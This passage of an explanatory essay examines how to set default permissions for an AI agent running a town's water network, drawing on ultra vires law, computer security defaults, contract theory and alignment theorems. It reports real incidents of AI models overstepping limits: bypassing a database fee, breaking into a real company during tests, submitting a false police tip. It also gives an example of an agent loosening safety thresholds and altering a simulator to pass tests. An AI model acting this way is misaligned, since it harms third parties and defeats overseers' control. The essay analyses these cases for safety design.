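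A case about planning advice shows that a council's implied powers must be directly connected to its functions. Richmond council charged developers for advice given before they applied for planning permission. The judges accepted that giving advice helped the council carry out its planning functions and was therefore incidental to them. But the charge was incidental only to the advice, Local Government Lawyer explains, so the council had no power to make it. Estates Gazette reports that charging required authority by "necessary implication", a much stricter test than whether a charge would be reasonable or useful.

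The courts have been more willing to allow an incidental act when it imposes nothing on anyone. In 2013, the UK Supreme Court upheld a system for licensing colleges to sponsor foreign students, although the Immigration Act did not mention one. Lord Sumption reasoned that the power to control immigration must extend to administrative measures that the Act does not spell out, but that without specific authority these could not be coercive or infringe other people's legal rights. Lord Carnwath reached the same result more cautiously, tying the licences to the Act's section on admission for study.

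The legal scholar Bruce Harris argues that government needs no special power to do things an ordinary person may do, such as distributing information or making contracts, as long as it doesn't break the law or interfere with anyone's rights. Public Law for Everyone calls this argument persuasive. On that view, Mr Justice Laws's rule properly applies only to acts that would otherwise be unlawful or would interfere with rights. Lord Carnwath thought counsel was wise not to rely on the idea.

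Parliament has since relaxed the rules for both companies and councils. Under the Companies Act 2006, a company's purposes are unrestricted unless its articles restrict them, according to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*. English local authorities now have the same general power to act as an individual has, even in ways that no public body has tried before, according to the official notes to the *Localism Act 2011*. Local Government Lawyer's *Is the Localism Act 2011 the law of unintended consequences?* traces this change to a case in which the courts stopped councils from setting up a mutual company, despite an earlier Act meant to give them broad powers. Plymouth City Council has since entered into an interest rate swap, and Local Government Lawyer's *Interest rate swaps* cites the general power as the change in the law.

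If the water council is in England, it may have very wide powers, but it has not necessarily passed them all to its AI system.

### Defaults in computer systems

Computer security has mostly settled on treating silence as denial. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight design principles. Under one of them, fail-safe defaults, a system should grant access only where someone has given permission. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* confirms that "no access" is still generally the safe default, although Windows also lets administrators deny access explicitly.

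The argument for the principle is that people notice a mistake in a list of permissions sooner than one in a list of exclusions. A legitimate user whom an engineer forgets to put on a list of permissions cannot get in and complains. If the engineer forgets to put an intruder on a list of exclusions, the intruder gets in, and in normal use nobody notices. The same holds for the water network. A repair crew will ring up within a day if the operator forgets to let the system order pipe clamps, but if the operator forgets to forbid it to lower the pressure at hydrants, nobody may find out until there is a fire.

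Databases often work on an assumption that looks similar. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gives the example of an airline's records. If they contain no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not make that journey. This closed-world assumption treats any basic fact the database cannot prove as false. It saves listing the flights that don't exist, which far outnumber those that do. Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry means only that the answer is unknown.

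When the closed-world assumption is applied to an authorisation, the result depends on what somebody chose to record. If the operator lists forbidden actions, an unlisted valve change is not forbidden, but if the operator lists permitted actions, the same change is not permitted. The person who designed the list therefore chose whether to allow or deny unlisted actions, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision.

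Storing both lists can make the problem worse. Reiter shows that the assumption can produce a contradiction when a database records that either A or B is true but cannot prove either. Suppose the operator records that every action is either permitted or forbidden, and neither list mentions the valve. The system then infers that the change is neither permitted nor forbidden, which contradicts the operator's record. Reiter proves that this cannot happen in a consistent Horn database, which has no statements offering two positive alternatives.

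The assumption also presumes total knowledge of the subject, as Reiter notes, and authorisations rarely meet that condition. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of an AI textbook on artint.info, likewise requires the agent to know everything relevant about the world. An airline meets the condition for its own flights because it knows all of them, but the water council's three prohibitions were never a complete list of what its members would object to.

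### Three defaults and five actions

The table below compares the three defaults on five actions that do not appear in the water council's resolution. The second column gives the decision the council would make if it knew the facts. The system does not know this decision in advance. The last column assumes that whoever answers the system's questions decides as the informed council would.

| Unlisted action | Acceptable to the council? | Allow | Deny | Ask |
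|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a leaking main | Yes | Correct | Leak continues | Short delay |
| Reading flow meters every minute instead of every hour | Yes | Correct | Leaks are harder to find | Needless question |
| Isolating a burst main at 3 a.m., with homes supplied by another route | Yes | Correct | Road floods | Road floods until someone answers |
| Lowering pressure until hydrants run weak | No | Fire crews lack water | Correct | Refused after a delay |
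| Publishing each household's night-time water use to find leaks | No | Burglars can see which homes are empty | Correct | Refused after a delay |

Allowing all five actions would be wrong for the last two, which both lie in the specification gap, and denying all five would be wrong for the first three. Asking about each action gets every decision right, but it interrupts somebody five times, and at 3 a.m. the delay itself causes harm.

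Counting errors is a poor way to choose, though, because another set of five would give different totals and the errors are not equally serious. A better comparison uses the expected cost of each default. Let p be the probability that the council would refuse an action, H the harm if an unacceptable action goes ahead, B the benefit lost if an acceptable one does not, and C the cost of asking. Then

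expected cost of allowing = pH

expected cost of denying = (1 − p)B

expected cost of asking = C, if the answer is always right

Some invented figures show how the best default changes with the action:

| Action | p | H | B | C | Allow | Deny | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading meters more often | 0.001 | £1,000 | £20 | £50 | £1 | £20 | £50 |
| Isolating a burst main at night | 0.02 | £5,000 | £20,000 | £3,000 | £100 | £19,600 | £3,000 |
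| Lowering a district's pressure | 0.05 | £200,000 | £1,000 | £50 | £10,000 | £950 | £50 |

Given these figures, the system should read the meters and isolate the burst without asking, but should ask about the pressure. A single default for all three actions would work badly for at least one of them.

The cost of asking about the pressure is low only if the answer is good. If the person who answers recognises a dangerous change with probability q and otherwise approves it, the expected cost of asking rises to C + (1 − q)pH. If q is 0.1, the operator's chance of understanding the options in the model of real authority, asking costs £50 + 0.9 × £10,000, or £9,050. That is only slightly better than allowing the change and far worse than denying it. On these figures, asking beats denying only if the person catches more than 91% of dangerous changes. A council that cannot supply an informed answer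 may therefore do better to forbid pressure changes until it can.

### Public body or free citizen?

The law's contrast between citizens and public bodies suggests that an AI system should by default be treated as a public body, which has only the powers someone has granted it. A citizen's freedom to act without giving reasons protects her own plans, but a system carrying out the council's authorisation has no plans of its own that the council set out to protect. It controls the valves for the council's purposes, much as Somerset held its land for particular purposes. It also exercises power over people who can't avoid it, since households can't switch to a network with different valves.

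A citizen who misuses her freedom can also be made to pay damages, and she may lose her reputation in the town. The water system has no money or reputation to lose, so the loss falls on the council and on whoever was harmed. The later relaxation of the law does little to weaken this argument, because it gave general powers to companies and councils, whose directors or elected members answer for what they do, whereas the system is an instrument of such a body.

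But treating the system as a public body would allow some unlisted actions, because public bodies have incidental powers. This doctrine gives rather good answers for most of the five actions. Repairing mains, reading meters and isolating bursts are all incidental to cutting losses. Publishing household water use would infringe people's privacy, so it would exceed Lord Sumption's limits. Lowering the pressure is harder to judge, because it is an ordinary way to reduce leakage and so seems incidental too. The doctrine would prevent it only if the system knew about the hydrants and the legal duty to keep up the pressure in the mains.

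What counts as incidental is also open to dispute. In the 1880 railway case, two of the judges below thought the contract was beyond the company's powers and two thought it was not, before the House of Lords settled the question. An AI system would have to make such judgements many times a day. (The law of agency has a related doctrine of implied authority.)

The biggest difference is timing. Ultra vires is largely a remedy after the event. A court can declare a contract such as a swap void years later, and the parties then sort out who owes what. But a ruling can't supply the water that a fire crew needed the night before, so somebody has to check the system's authority before it takes a physical or irreversible action. This is closer to how computer security works than to how courts work.

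### When every useful step is unlisted

Strict denial, the rule that the system may do only what the council has expressly permitted, faces a serious objection here. The council ordered the system to cut losses by 20% but granted it no particular powers, so under this rule the system would have no permitted way to carry out the order.

The council could not easily fix this with a longer list either. To repair one leak, the system might compare meter readings, consult a map of the pipes, choose a crew, order a clamp, book a road closure, warn residents, shut a valve, test the repair and update the records. Most of these steps contain smaller ones. If a repair takes 40 steps and each independently has a 95% chance of being on the list, the system could complete only about 13% of repairs without being stopped. Even at 99% per step, it would complete only about two-thirds.

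When anything not listed is forbidden, people who draft permissions respond by making them broader. Machins' *Objects clause and Memorandum of Association* describes a time when companies had only the powers in their founding documents. Lawyers then wrote long, unwieldy lists of permitted activities and often added a catch-all for anything ancillary. An operator whose repair crews keep waiting for permission has the same incentive, and might well add "any action needed to reduce losses" to the system's permissions. The default would still be denial, but the new clause would permit almost anything that reduces losses, including lowering the pressure at hydrants.

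The objection defeats a rule that forbids every unauthorised step, but it is weaker against a rule that forbids only unauthorised kinds of action. The council could grant the system powers to monitor the network, repair pipes and isolate bursts, and let it take whatever steps directly serve those powers. The system could then order a clamp without separate permission, but it would need permission to change a district's normal pressure, which is a different kind of action and affects different people. It would also need permission for anything that only helps to pay for a repair, such as selling advertising space on the barriers around the hole. A council can write such a list of powers in an evening, and deployed agents already use similar lists of permitted commands (allowlists).

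Somebody still has to decide how broadly to define each power. "Repair pipes" might cover replacing a whole street's mains, and "monitor the network" might cover recording when each household runs a bath. Powers that are too narrow make the system keep stopping to ask, while powers that are too broad let it cite an express permission for actions the council never considered.

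## Why prohibitions cannot all be listed in advance

A council that finds a list of powers too hard to write may instead let the system do anything that is not forbidden. This is safe only if the prohibitions cover nearly everything the council would refuse. The water council wrote three prohibitions and could easily write thirty, but there are several reasons to doubt that any list would be long enough.

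### Too many plans to check

Suppose the operator gives the system 50 possible tool calls, such as "close valve 12", "order a pipe clamp" or "publish a notice", and the system makes plans of six steps. Each step can be any of the 50 calls, so the number of plans is

50⁶ = 15,625,000,000

An official who checked one plan a second, day and night, would need about 495 years to check them all. If only one plan in a million were unacceptable, there would still be more than 15,000 to forbid. Connecting a 51st call would add nearly 2 billion plans. Real agents often take far more than six steps, and most calls have their own settings, such as how far to close the valve.

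One prohibition can rule out many plans, so the number of plans alone proves little. Banning a single call removes every plan that contains it, which here is about 1.8 billion. If harm always came from a particular call, the council could review all 50 calls in an afternoon. The number of plans becomes a problem when calls that are harmless separately cause harm in combination.

Water networks have many such combinations, because engineers build in alternative routes so that closing one valve doesn't cut anyone off. Suppose two mains supply a hospital. Closing the valve on either main is routine, but closing both cuts off the hospital's water. Banning either closure would prevent ordinary repairs, so the council has to forbid closing both at once. A district with 40 valves has 780 pairs to consider, 9,880 groups of three, and about 1.1 trillion ways to set all the valves open or shut.

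Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a similar case at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was helping a company researcher when it learned that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor an access token. It used a token to query the agency's database without paying the fee. Opening a public page, receiving a token and sending a query are all ordinary steps, and someone reviewing each one separately would have had little reason to forbid it.

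The council can rule out some combinations by forbidding their result. The rule "Never leave the hospital without water" covers every combination of valve settings that would cut off its supply. But a council member has to think of the hospital first, and the system has to work out which settings those are.

### Circumstances nobody mentioned

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave the name "qualification problem" to the difficulty of stating every condition on which a rule depends. In a 1980 paper he gave the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost unusable, and a reader will still think of another.

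The same paper discusses the old puzzle of ferrying three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a boat that holds two. McCarthy imagines someone who proposes walking upstream and crossing by a bridge. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, he replies that it doesn't rule one out. If the puzzle-setter then excludes bridges, he suggests a helicopter, in effect treating anything not yet excluded as permitted.

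A council cannot list in advance every exception to what it allows or forbids. Lowering water pressure at night may be acceptable unless there is a fire, a hospital ward is running dialysis machines, or the drop could let dirty groundwater seep into cracked pipes. The ban on disconnecting households presumably has exceptions too, for instance if sewage has entered the main that supplies them, and these exceptions would need exceptions of their own.

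McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, lets a program draw conclusions without a full list of exceptions. The programmer writes a rule of the form

if a is a routine action and a is not abnormal, then a is acceptable

and the program assumes that the only abnormal cases are those that its facts oblige it to recognise. If someone adds a fact that makes a case abnormal, the program withdraws its earlier conclusion. This would protect the hydrants only if somebody had recorded that they need pressure and that weakening them counts as abnormal. Otherwise the program would conclude that lowering the pressure is fine. A modern language model knows a good deal about hydrants without anyone recording it, which helps, but it may not know that one block of flats in this town depends on a single old main.

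A false belief about the circumstances can also make a necessary prohibition look pointless. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) describes exercises in which a Claude model had to find secret data on another machine. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access and set no limits on where to look. A rule against attacking real companies would have seemed unnecessary on an isolated machine, but a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about had given the machines internet access.

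In one scenario, the fictional target had the same name as a real internet domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into its systems, partly through weak passwords. In two of those runs, it wrongly concluded that the testers had included the company on purpose. Such cases were rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. It adds that the models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring it applies to its public products.

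### Words with unsettled edges

A council that has foreseen a danger still has to describe it in words whose scope may be unclear. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this difficulty in 1958 with a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly forbids cars, but it may or may not forbid bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he called this feature open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

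Hart traced open texture to two limits on anyone who makes rules. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their aims are partly undecided. Whoever banned vehicles from the park wanted it to be peaceful and was thinking of cars. They never considered whether to give up some of that peace so that a child could enjoy an electric toy car. When a child brings one, somebody has to make that choice for the first time. However well an AI system understands language, it may not find the answer in the rule, because the answer may not exist yet.

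The water council's ban on disconnecting households has the same weakness. It clearly covers cutting off a family that hasn't paid its bill, but it may not cover a two-hour shutdown of a street for repairs, or a fall in pressure that leaves top-floor taps dry every evening although no valve to any home is shut. The council could define disconnection as reducing a home's flow below 9 litres a minute for more than an hour. That would settle both cases, but it would forbid the repair, which the council wants, and permit 55-minute cuts repeated all day.

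Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected in a 1958 reply to Hart that even the core is less secure than Hart supposed. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working wartime truck in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, yet the rule's purpose may give no reason to exclude it. If Fuller is right, one cannot reliably apply even a well-drafted prohibition by matching words to facts, which is how a harness usually applies its rules.

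### The false police tip

In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to the company's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but "did not rule out form submissions".

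Late in the evening of 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website. In the page's tip form, the model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch, left the name and contact boxes empty, and submitted the form. The page contained no description of a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

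No investigator received the tip. Police later found it in the website's records, marked as spam, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September. The police say the company told them on 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the submission unacceptable.

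Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company attributes most of the behaviour in the report to persistence, where the model works around a restriction because it cannot finish its task otherwise. In the case of the tip, however, it says the model seems only to have been producing example content, without trying to mislead anyone. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic says this view may change. If the explanation is correct, an agent can enter the specification gap without pursuing its goal very hard.

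The obvious repair is to add a line to the instructions. Several candidates would have covered the tip, but each has a drawback:

| Added line | Would it have covered the tip? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Do not submit any form | Yes | Also stops searches and filters, which many websites build as forms |
| Do not contact the police | Yes | Misses courts, hospitals and child-protection hotlines |
| Do not submit false statements | Yes, unless the model regards example text as no statement at all | Stops harmless invented entries, which a test of example tasks may need |
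| Do not send anything that a person might read and act on | Yes | The model has to judge who, if anyone, will read it |

The last line is probably the best. It doesn't affect searches, it covers the courts and the hotlines, and its drafter need not have thought of murder investigations. It is also much easier to write after the event than before it.

A rule against sending the police tip would not necessarily have prevented it. Search Engine Journal reports that in another evaluation, the same model had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Both models had a relevant prohibition but misread their situation. If the model had still sent the police tip despite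 a rule against it, it would have breached a stated prohibition instead of acting where the rules had a gap.

The testers probably did not mean "anything destructive" to cover the tip, though it could be read that way. A false lead can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and either could damage an investigation. But engineers usually call an action destructive when it deletes or overwrites something, and the other items on the list concern accounts, personal data and money. The phrase also forbids submitting destructive things, which suggests that other submissions are allowed. Anthropic evidently did not read it as covering the tip. In Hart's terms, a false tip falls in the penumbra of "destructive", while deleting a record falls in its core.

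A human tester with the same list would hardly have needed to be told not to invent evidence about a murder. She would know that it is wrong, and Pennsylvania law makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime. Whoever wrote the instructions could leave this out for a human reader, and perhaps assumed they could do the same for the model.

Anthropic responded mainly by restricting what its models could reach. It ended the testing process that led to the tip and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. These restrictions shrink A, the set of actions the system can take, and remove the need to foresee what a model might do on a randomly selected web page.

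### The cost of one more prohibition

Economists have studied the same difficulty in contracts. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every circumstance that might arise. Oliver Hart and John Moore developed much of the theory of what happens when parties cannot write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this theory to AI and gives the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't provide for a hurricane that destroys the crop, or for peas that arrive rotten.

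In a 1999 survey, the economist Jean Tirole grouped the usual explanations for incomplete contracts into three: the parties cannot foresee every contingency, writing down even the foreseeable ones costs too much, and a court can enforce a contract only if it can understand the terms and verify the facts. The hydrants illustrate the first, but the other two can leave gaps even when council members have foreseen a danger.

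Suppose it takes £500 of members' and officers' time to draft and agree one prohibition. It would prevent £200,000 of harm, but the danger has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising. The prohibition is worth £200 on average, so the council sensibly leaves it out. If there are 1,000 independent dangers of this kind, the chance that at least one of them arises is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The council made no mistake about any of them. Forbidding all 1,000 would have cost £500,000 to avoid an expected loss of £200,000. The same reasoning supports prohibitions against dangers that are likely or very harmful, so a short list can still be worth writing.

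A language model could now draft 1,000 prohibitions in minutes. But the council's members are responsible for the list, so they should read it, which would take more than 33 hours at two minutes per item. If they approve it unread, they may forbid a lot of work they want done, and the operator will soon ask them to relax it.

Tirole's third difficulty, proof before a court, has a close equivalent in the harness. Software can enforce the £2 million limit by adding up orders, but it cannot enforce a rule to keep hydrants usable if no hydrant has a sensor. Economists call a term non-contractible when nobody can verify it at a reasonable cost or describe it unambiguously. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare such terms to goals that engineers cannot build into an AI system because no known training method would teach them.

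The paper is mainly about reward functions, the numerical scores that guide a system's training, and it concludes that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". This conclusion applies less strictly to a council's written prohibitions, because a language model can use background knowledge to interpret words, whereas a reward function counts only what its designers included. But limited foresight, the effort of drafting and the difficulty of checking affect both prohibitions and reward functions.

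Parties sometimes leave gaps in a contract on purpose. They may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or leave the matter to a judge who will have better information. A council can reasonably do the same if it will hear of new facts before the system acts on them. Other omissions serve only one side. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe parties who know a contingency is missing but keep quiet because raising it would reveal information that makes the contract worth less to them. A supplier who knows that its system tends to save water by lowering the pressure has little incentive to say so while the council is drafting its prohibitions.

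When a contract leaves something unsettled, somebody still has to decide it. Hart and Moore, building on earlier work by Hart and Sanford Grossman, treat ownership of an asset as the right to make these remaining decisions. They find that the right should go to the party whose decisions on unsettled matters most affect the joint result. A council could use this finding to decide whether its engineers or its AI system should make the remaining choices about valves. If the council never considers the question, whoever controls the valves will make those choices, which in the water example is the AI system.

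### Agreeing on values instead of events

In 1999, the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the assumption that unforeseen events make contracts less effective. They proved that parties who cannot describe future events may still do as well as if they could, as long as they can foresee what those events might be worth to them and how likely each value is. The contract sets up a procedure that the parties use after the events have happened, when they are easy to describe.

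A simplified example shows how this can work. Suppose a human contractor runs the water network under a contract that doesn't mention hydrants. Both sides know only that some future change might cost the council either £1,000 or £200,000. They agree on the following procedure:

1. The contractor proposes a change and the council declares what it would cost. The change goes ahead if the council declares £1,000, and does not if it declares £200,000.
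2. The contractor may challenge a declaration of £200,000. The council must then pay £500,000, whatever happens next, and choose whether to accept the change with £50,000 in compensation from the contractor or to refuse it.
3. If the council accepts, the contractor receives the council's £500,000. If the council refuses, the contractor must also pay £500,000, and both payments go to a third party.

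If the change would really cost £200,000, the council would refuse £50,000 for it, so a contractor who knows this will not challenge. If the change would cost only £1,000, the council would accept the £50,000. The contractor would therefore challenge a false declaration, and the council does better to tell the truth. The contract lets only the cheap changes go ahead without having to describe any of them, and neither side ever has to pay a penalty.

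The theorem holds only if both parties can assign probabilities to their possible gains and losses, and both observe the true values once the events have occurred, even if a court cannot. They must also be able to commit not to renegotiate, or be averse to risk. Renegotiation would be a problem in the example, because if the council refused the change after a challenge, both sides would rather cancel the penalties than pay them to a stranger. Ilya Segal, and separately Hart and Moore, showed in 1999 that when parties are indifferent to risk and cannot rule out renegotiation, the advantage of a detailed contract over no contract may almost disappear as the number of possible trades grows.

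A council rarely meets these conditions. It must know that it may face losses of that size and how likely they are, though it need not foresee the hydrants themselves. If its members rank the options differently, as the water council's members did, the council may have no single value to declare. The second condition is even harder to meet. A council that mostly sees a quarterly figure for water losses will not observe that hydrants have become weak, and an AI system may be able to estimate the harm better than the council can. The penalties also have no obvious equivalent for an AI system, which has no money. The council could fine the supplier instead, but the supplier may know no more about a particular valve than the council does.

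Even if a council could satisfy every condition, it would not have a complete list of prohibitions, because the procedure has the council declare its view each time the contractor proposes a change. The procedure is closer to a default rule of asking than to a ban, and it needs someone on the council's side to be available and informed each time.

### Forbidding outcomes instead of actions

A council can also try to avoid the problem by forbidding outcomes. "Do no serious harm" covers every one of the 15.6 billion plans, as well as any plan that uses a tool the operator connects next year. Nobody has to think of hydrants first. AI developers rely on general guidance of a similar kind. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, consists mostly of considerations for the model to weigh, so that it can act well in situations that rules "might fail to anticipate", though it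 also contains a few absolute prohibitions. (The police tip is weak evidence about that document, because Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 three months before publishing it.)

A ban on serious harm leaves the system to predict what will happen and to decide what counts as serious. Suppose lowering the water pressure weakens the hydrant outside a block of flats. If a serious fire breaks out there once in a hundred years, and the weaker hydrant would make a difference in one such fire out of ten, lowering the pressure carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year. One council member may consider this a serious harm because lives are at stake, while another may reply that digging up roads to repair the mains also puts lives at risk. The system can hardly repair anything if it treats every small risk to life as serious, but if it accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000 in each of 50 districts, the chance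 of at least one disaster is nearly 5% a year.

More modest outcome rules have the same difficulty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot moving boxes across a room finds a vase in its path. An instruction to minimise its impact on the environment seems to protect the vase. But if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery. The instruction would need a different interpretation in each case. A human mover would interpret it using her knowledge of what her community would condemn. Lawyers would describe part of that knowledge as implied terms, but nobody has written all of it down.

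A ban on serious harm might not have covered the police tip. The website marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases in its report as minimal. Judged by results, the model did no serious harm. The police replied that their safeguards had limited the impact, but that this did not make it less serious for an AI system to present invented information as a person's knowledge of a homicide. A rule about expected harm would fit the police's view better, but following it would require the model to estimate how a police department handles anonymous tips.

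The council could make its outcome rule more specific, for example by requiring every hydrant to supply at least 20 litres a second. That rule is easy to interpret and a sensor can check it, but the council will write it only if members have thought of hydrants. A more general rule requires less foresight from the council but more interpretation by the system. Specific limits are better for dangers that members can foresee and would most regret. For dangers they cannot foresee, a general ban protects only as well as the system interprets it.

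## How the pursuit of a goal reaches actions nobody considered

An incomplete list of prohibitions would matter less if the system rarely came across the actions missing from it. In the earlier count of 15.6 billion six-step plans, only one in a million was unacceptable, so a system that picked plans at random would hardly ever pick a bad one. But AI agents look for plans that reach the goal efficiently, and harmful plans often seem efficient because they use up something that neither the goal nor the list of prohibitions takes into account.

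Suppose 1,000 plans would cut the town's water losses by 20%, and the ten cheapest do it by weakening hydrants. A plan chosen at random has a 1% chance of being one of those ten. A system that examines 50 plans at random and takes the cheapest has about a 40% chance of choosing one, and a system that examines all 1,000 is certain to. A more thorough search makes the harmful choice more likely, even though the goal is the same.

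### Why unnamed attributes run down

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model what happens when a person gives a capable system an incomplete goal. The world has L attributes that the person values, such as the amount of water saved, the strength of the hydrants and the condition of the roads. Her utility, U, rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, which the model expresses as a constraint:

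C(s₁, s₂, …, s_L) ≤ 0

Here s₁ to s_L are the levels of the attributes, and C increases when any of them increases. Once the resources are fully in use, the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The goal includes only J of the L attributes, where J < L, and the system keeps changing the world to raise its score on those J.

If this process settles, every attribute that the goal leaves out ends at its minimum. Suppose the goal doesn't name hydrant strength. While hydrant strength is above its minimum, the system can lower it slightly and raise its score by putting the freed resources into an attribute the goal does name. The process can therefore settle only once hydrant strength reaches its minimum.

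An attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. Take any level of utility, however low. A system that fully optimises any incomplete goal will eventually push the person's utility below that level if two conditions hold:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set.)
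- At least one unnamed attribute can fall low enough.

The compactness condition holds, for example, when an attribute's benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, given some technical assumptions. If the condition fails, harm is no longer guaranteed, because a system could pursue some incomplete goals indefinitely while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

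The paper's own example is a system that recommends online content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may not add up to more than 100. Suppose the goal names only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values, the system might pass through these stages:

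| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score on the goal | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designer gains at first, so anyone who checked the system midway would conclude that she had chosen the goal well. By the end she is worse off than at the start, even though the score has risen throughout. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same eventual loss no matter which two attributes the goal includes.

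In this model, a prohibition raises the minimum of one attribute. The water council's ban on disconnecting households, for instance, stops the system from running down that part of the service. But the theorem still applies if even one unnamed attribute has a low enough minimum, so the town may be harmed through a fourth attribute even when prohibitions protect three others.

The theorem concerns a system that never stops optimising, so it fits the operator's instruction to minimise measured losses much better than the council's target of 20%.

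### Changing the goal along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is to make the system keep every attribute not named in its goal unchanged, so that any gain in its score is a real gain for the person. But the system would have to protect many attributes that nobody has identified to it, and the researchers expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

The other remedy is to let the person check the state of the world at regular intervals and then change the goal or switch the system off. Checking alone guarantees nothing, because the system might wreck an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain before she next looks. In the worst case, she can do no better than switch it off at once. The guarantee therefore also requires the system to be efficient, meaning that it sacrifices unnamed attributes only as far as this helps the named ones. If the goal names the J attributes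 that currently matter most to her per unit of resources, any sufficiently small change that raises the score also leaves her better off. She must then update the goal before the system moves too far. In the content example, she would name revenue and engagement at the start and stop the system midway, when all four attributes matter equally.

A council would find this difficult. The system must change the world slowly enough for people to react, but a system that adjusts valves every ten minutes makes nearly 13,000 adjustments between quarterly meetings. The person must also see the state of the world, but the water council mostly sees a figure for losses. The model includes only one person; Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work.

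### How much information a safe goal needs

A longer resolution could name more attributes, which raises the question of how long it would have to be. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a lower bound on the information that a goal must carry to be safe. They consider fixed goals that score outcomes without regard to how the agent produced them. Their conditions make random behaviour fairly harmless, because an agent needs competence to do great damage. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which lies between the value of such uninformed behaviour and the much lower value, v, of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal. (More exactly, v includes a small allowance for variation.) To stay above the threshold, the goal must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designer wants:

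(1 / p) × [V log₂(V / v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V) / (1 − v))]

The part in square brackets is larger when safe outcomes are harder to find. The quantity p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to reach, averaged over the environments it might face. A small p increases the requirement because the first safe outcome on the designer's list may be impossible, so the goal has to specify alternatives.

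If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. At 8 bits per character, a 3,000-character page holds 24,000 bits, so the council would need at least 97 pages. Real outcomes may be far harder to reach than a one-in-a-million outcome.

The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. This is unrealistic, because if weak hydrants are bad on Monday, they are also bad on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes that share a value, and argue that the amount of information required can remain very large. Some of that information can come from a language model's background knowledge, so the theorem doesn't prove that a one-page resolution is unsafe, but it does imply that the system has to get whatever information a short resolution leaves out from somewhere else.

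One illustration of the danger is a programming agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes.

One remedy in the paper is to limit how hard the agent optimises, for example by keeping it close to its earlier behaviour or stopping its training early. The paper proves that some combination of goal and restraint can beat uninformed behaviour even when the goal carries very little information, but the proof doesn't show how much restraint an operator should apply.

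### Blocking one route at a time

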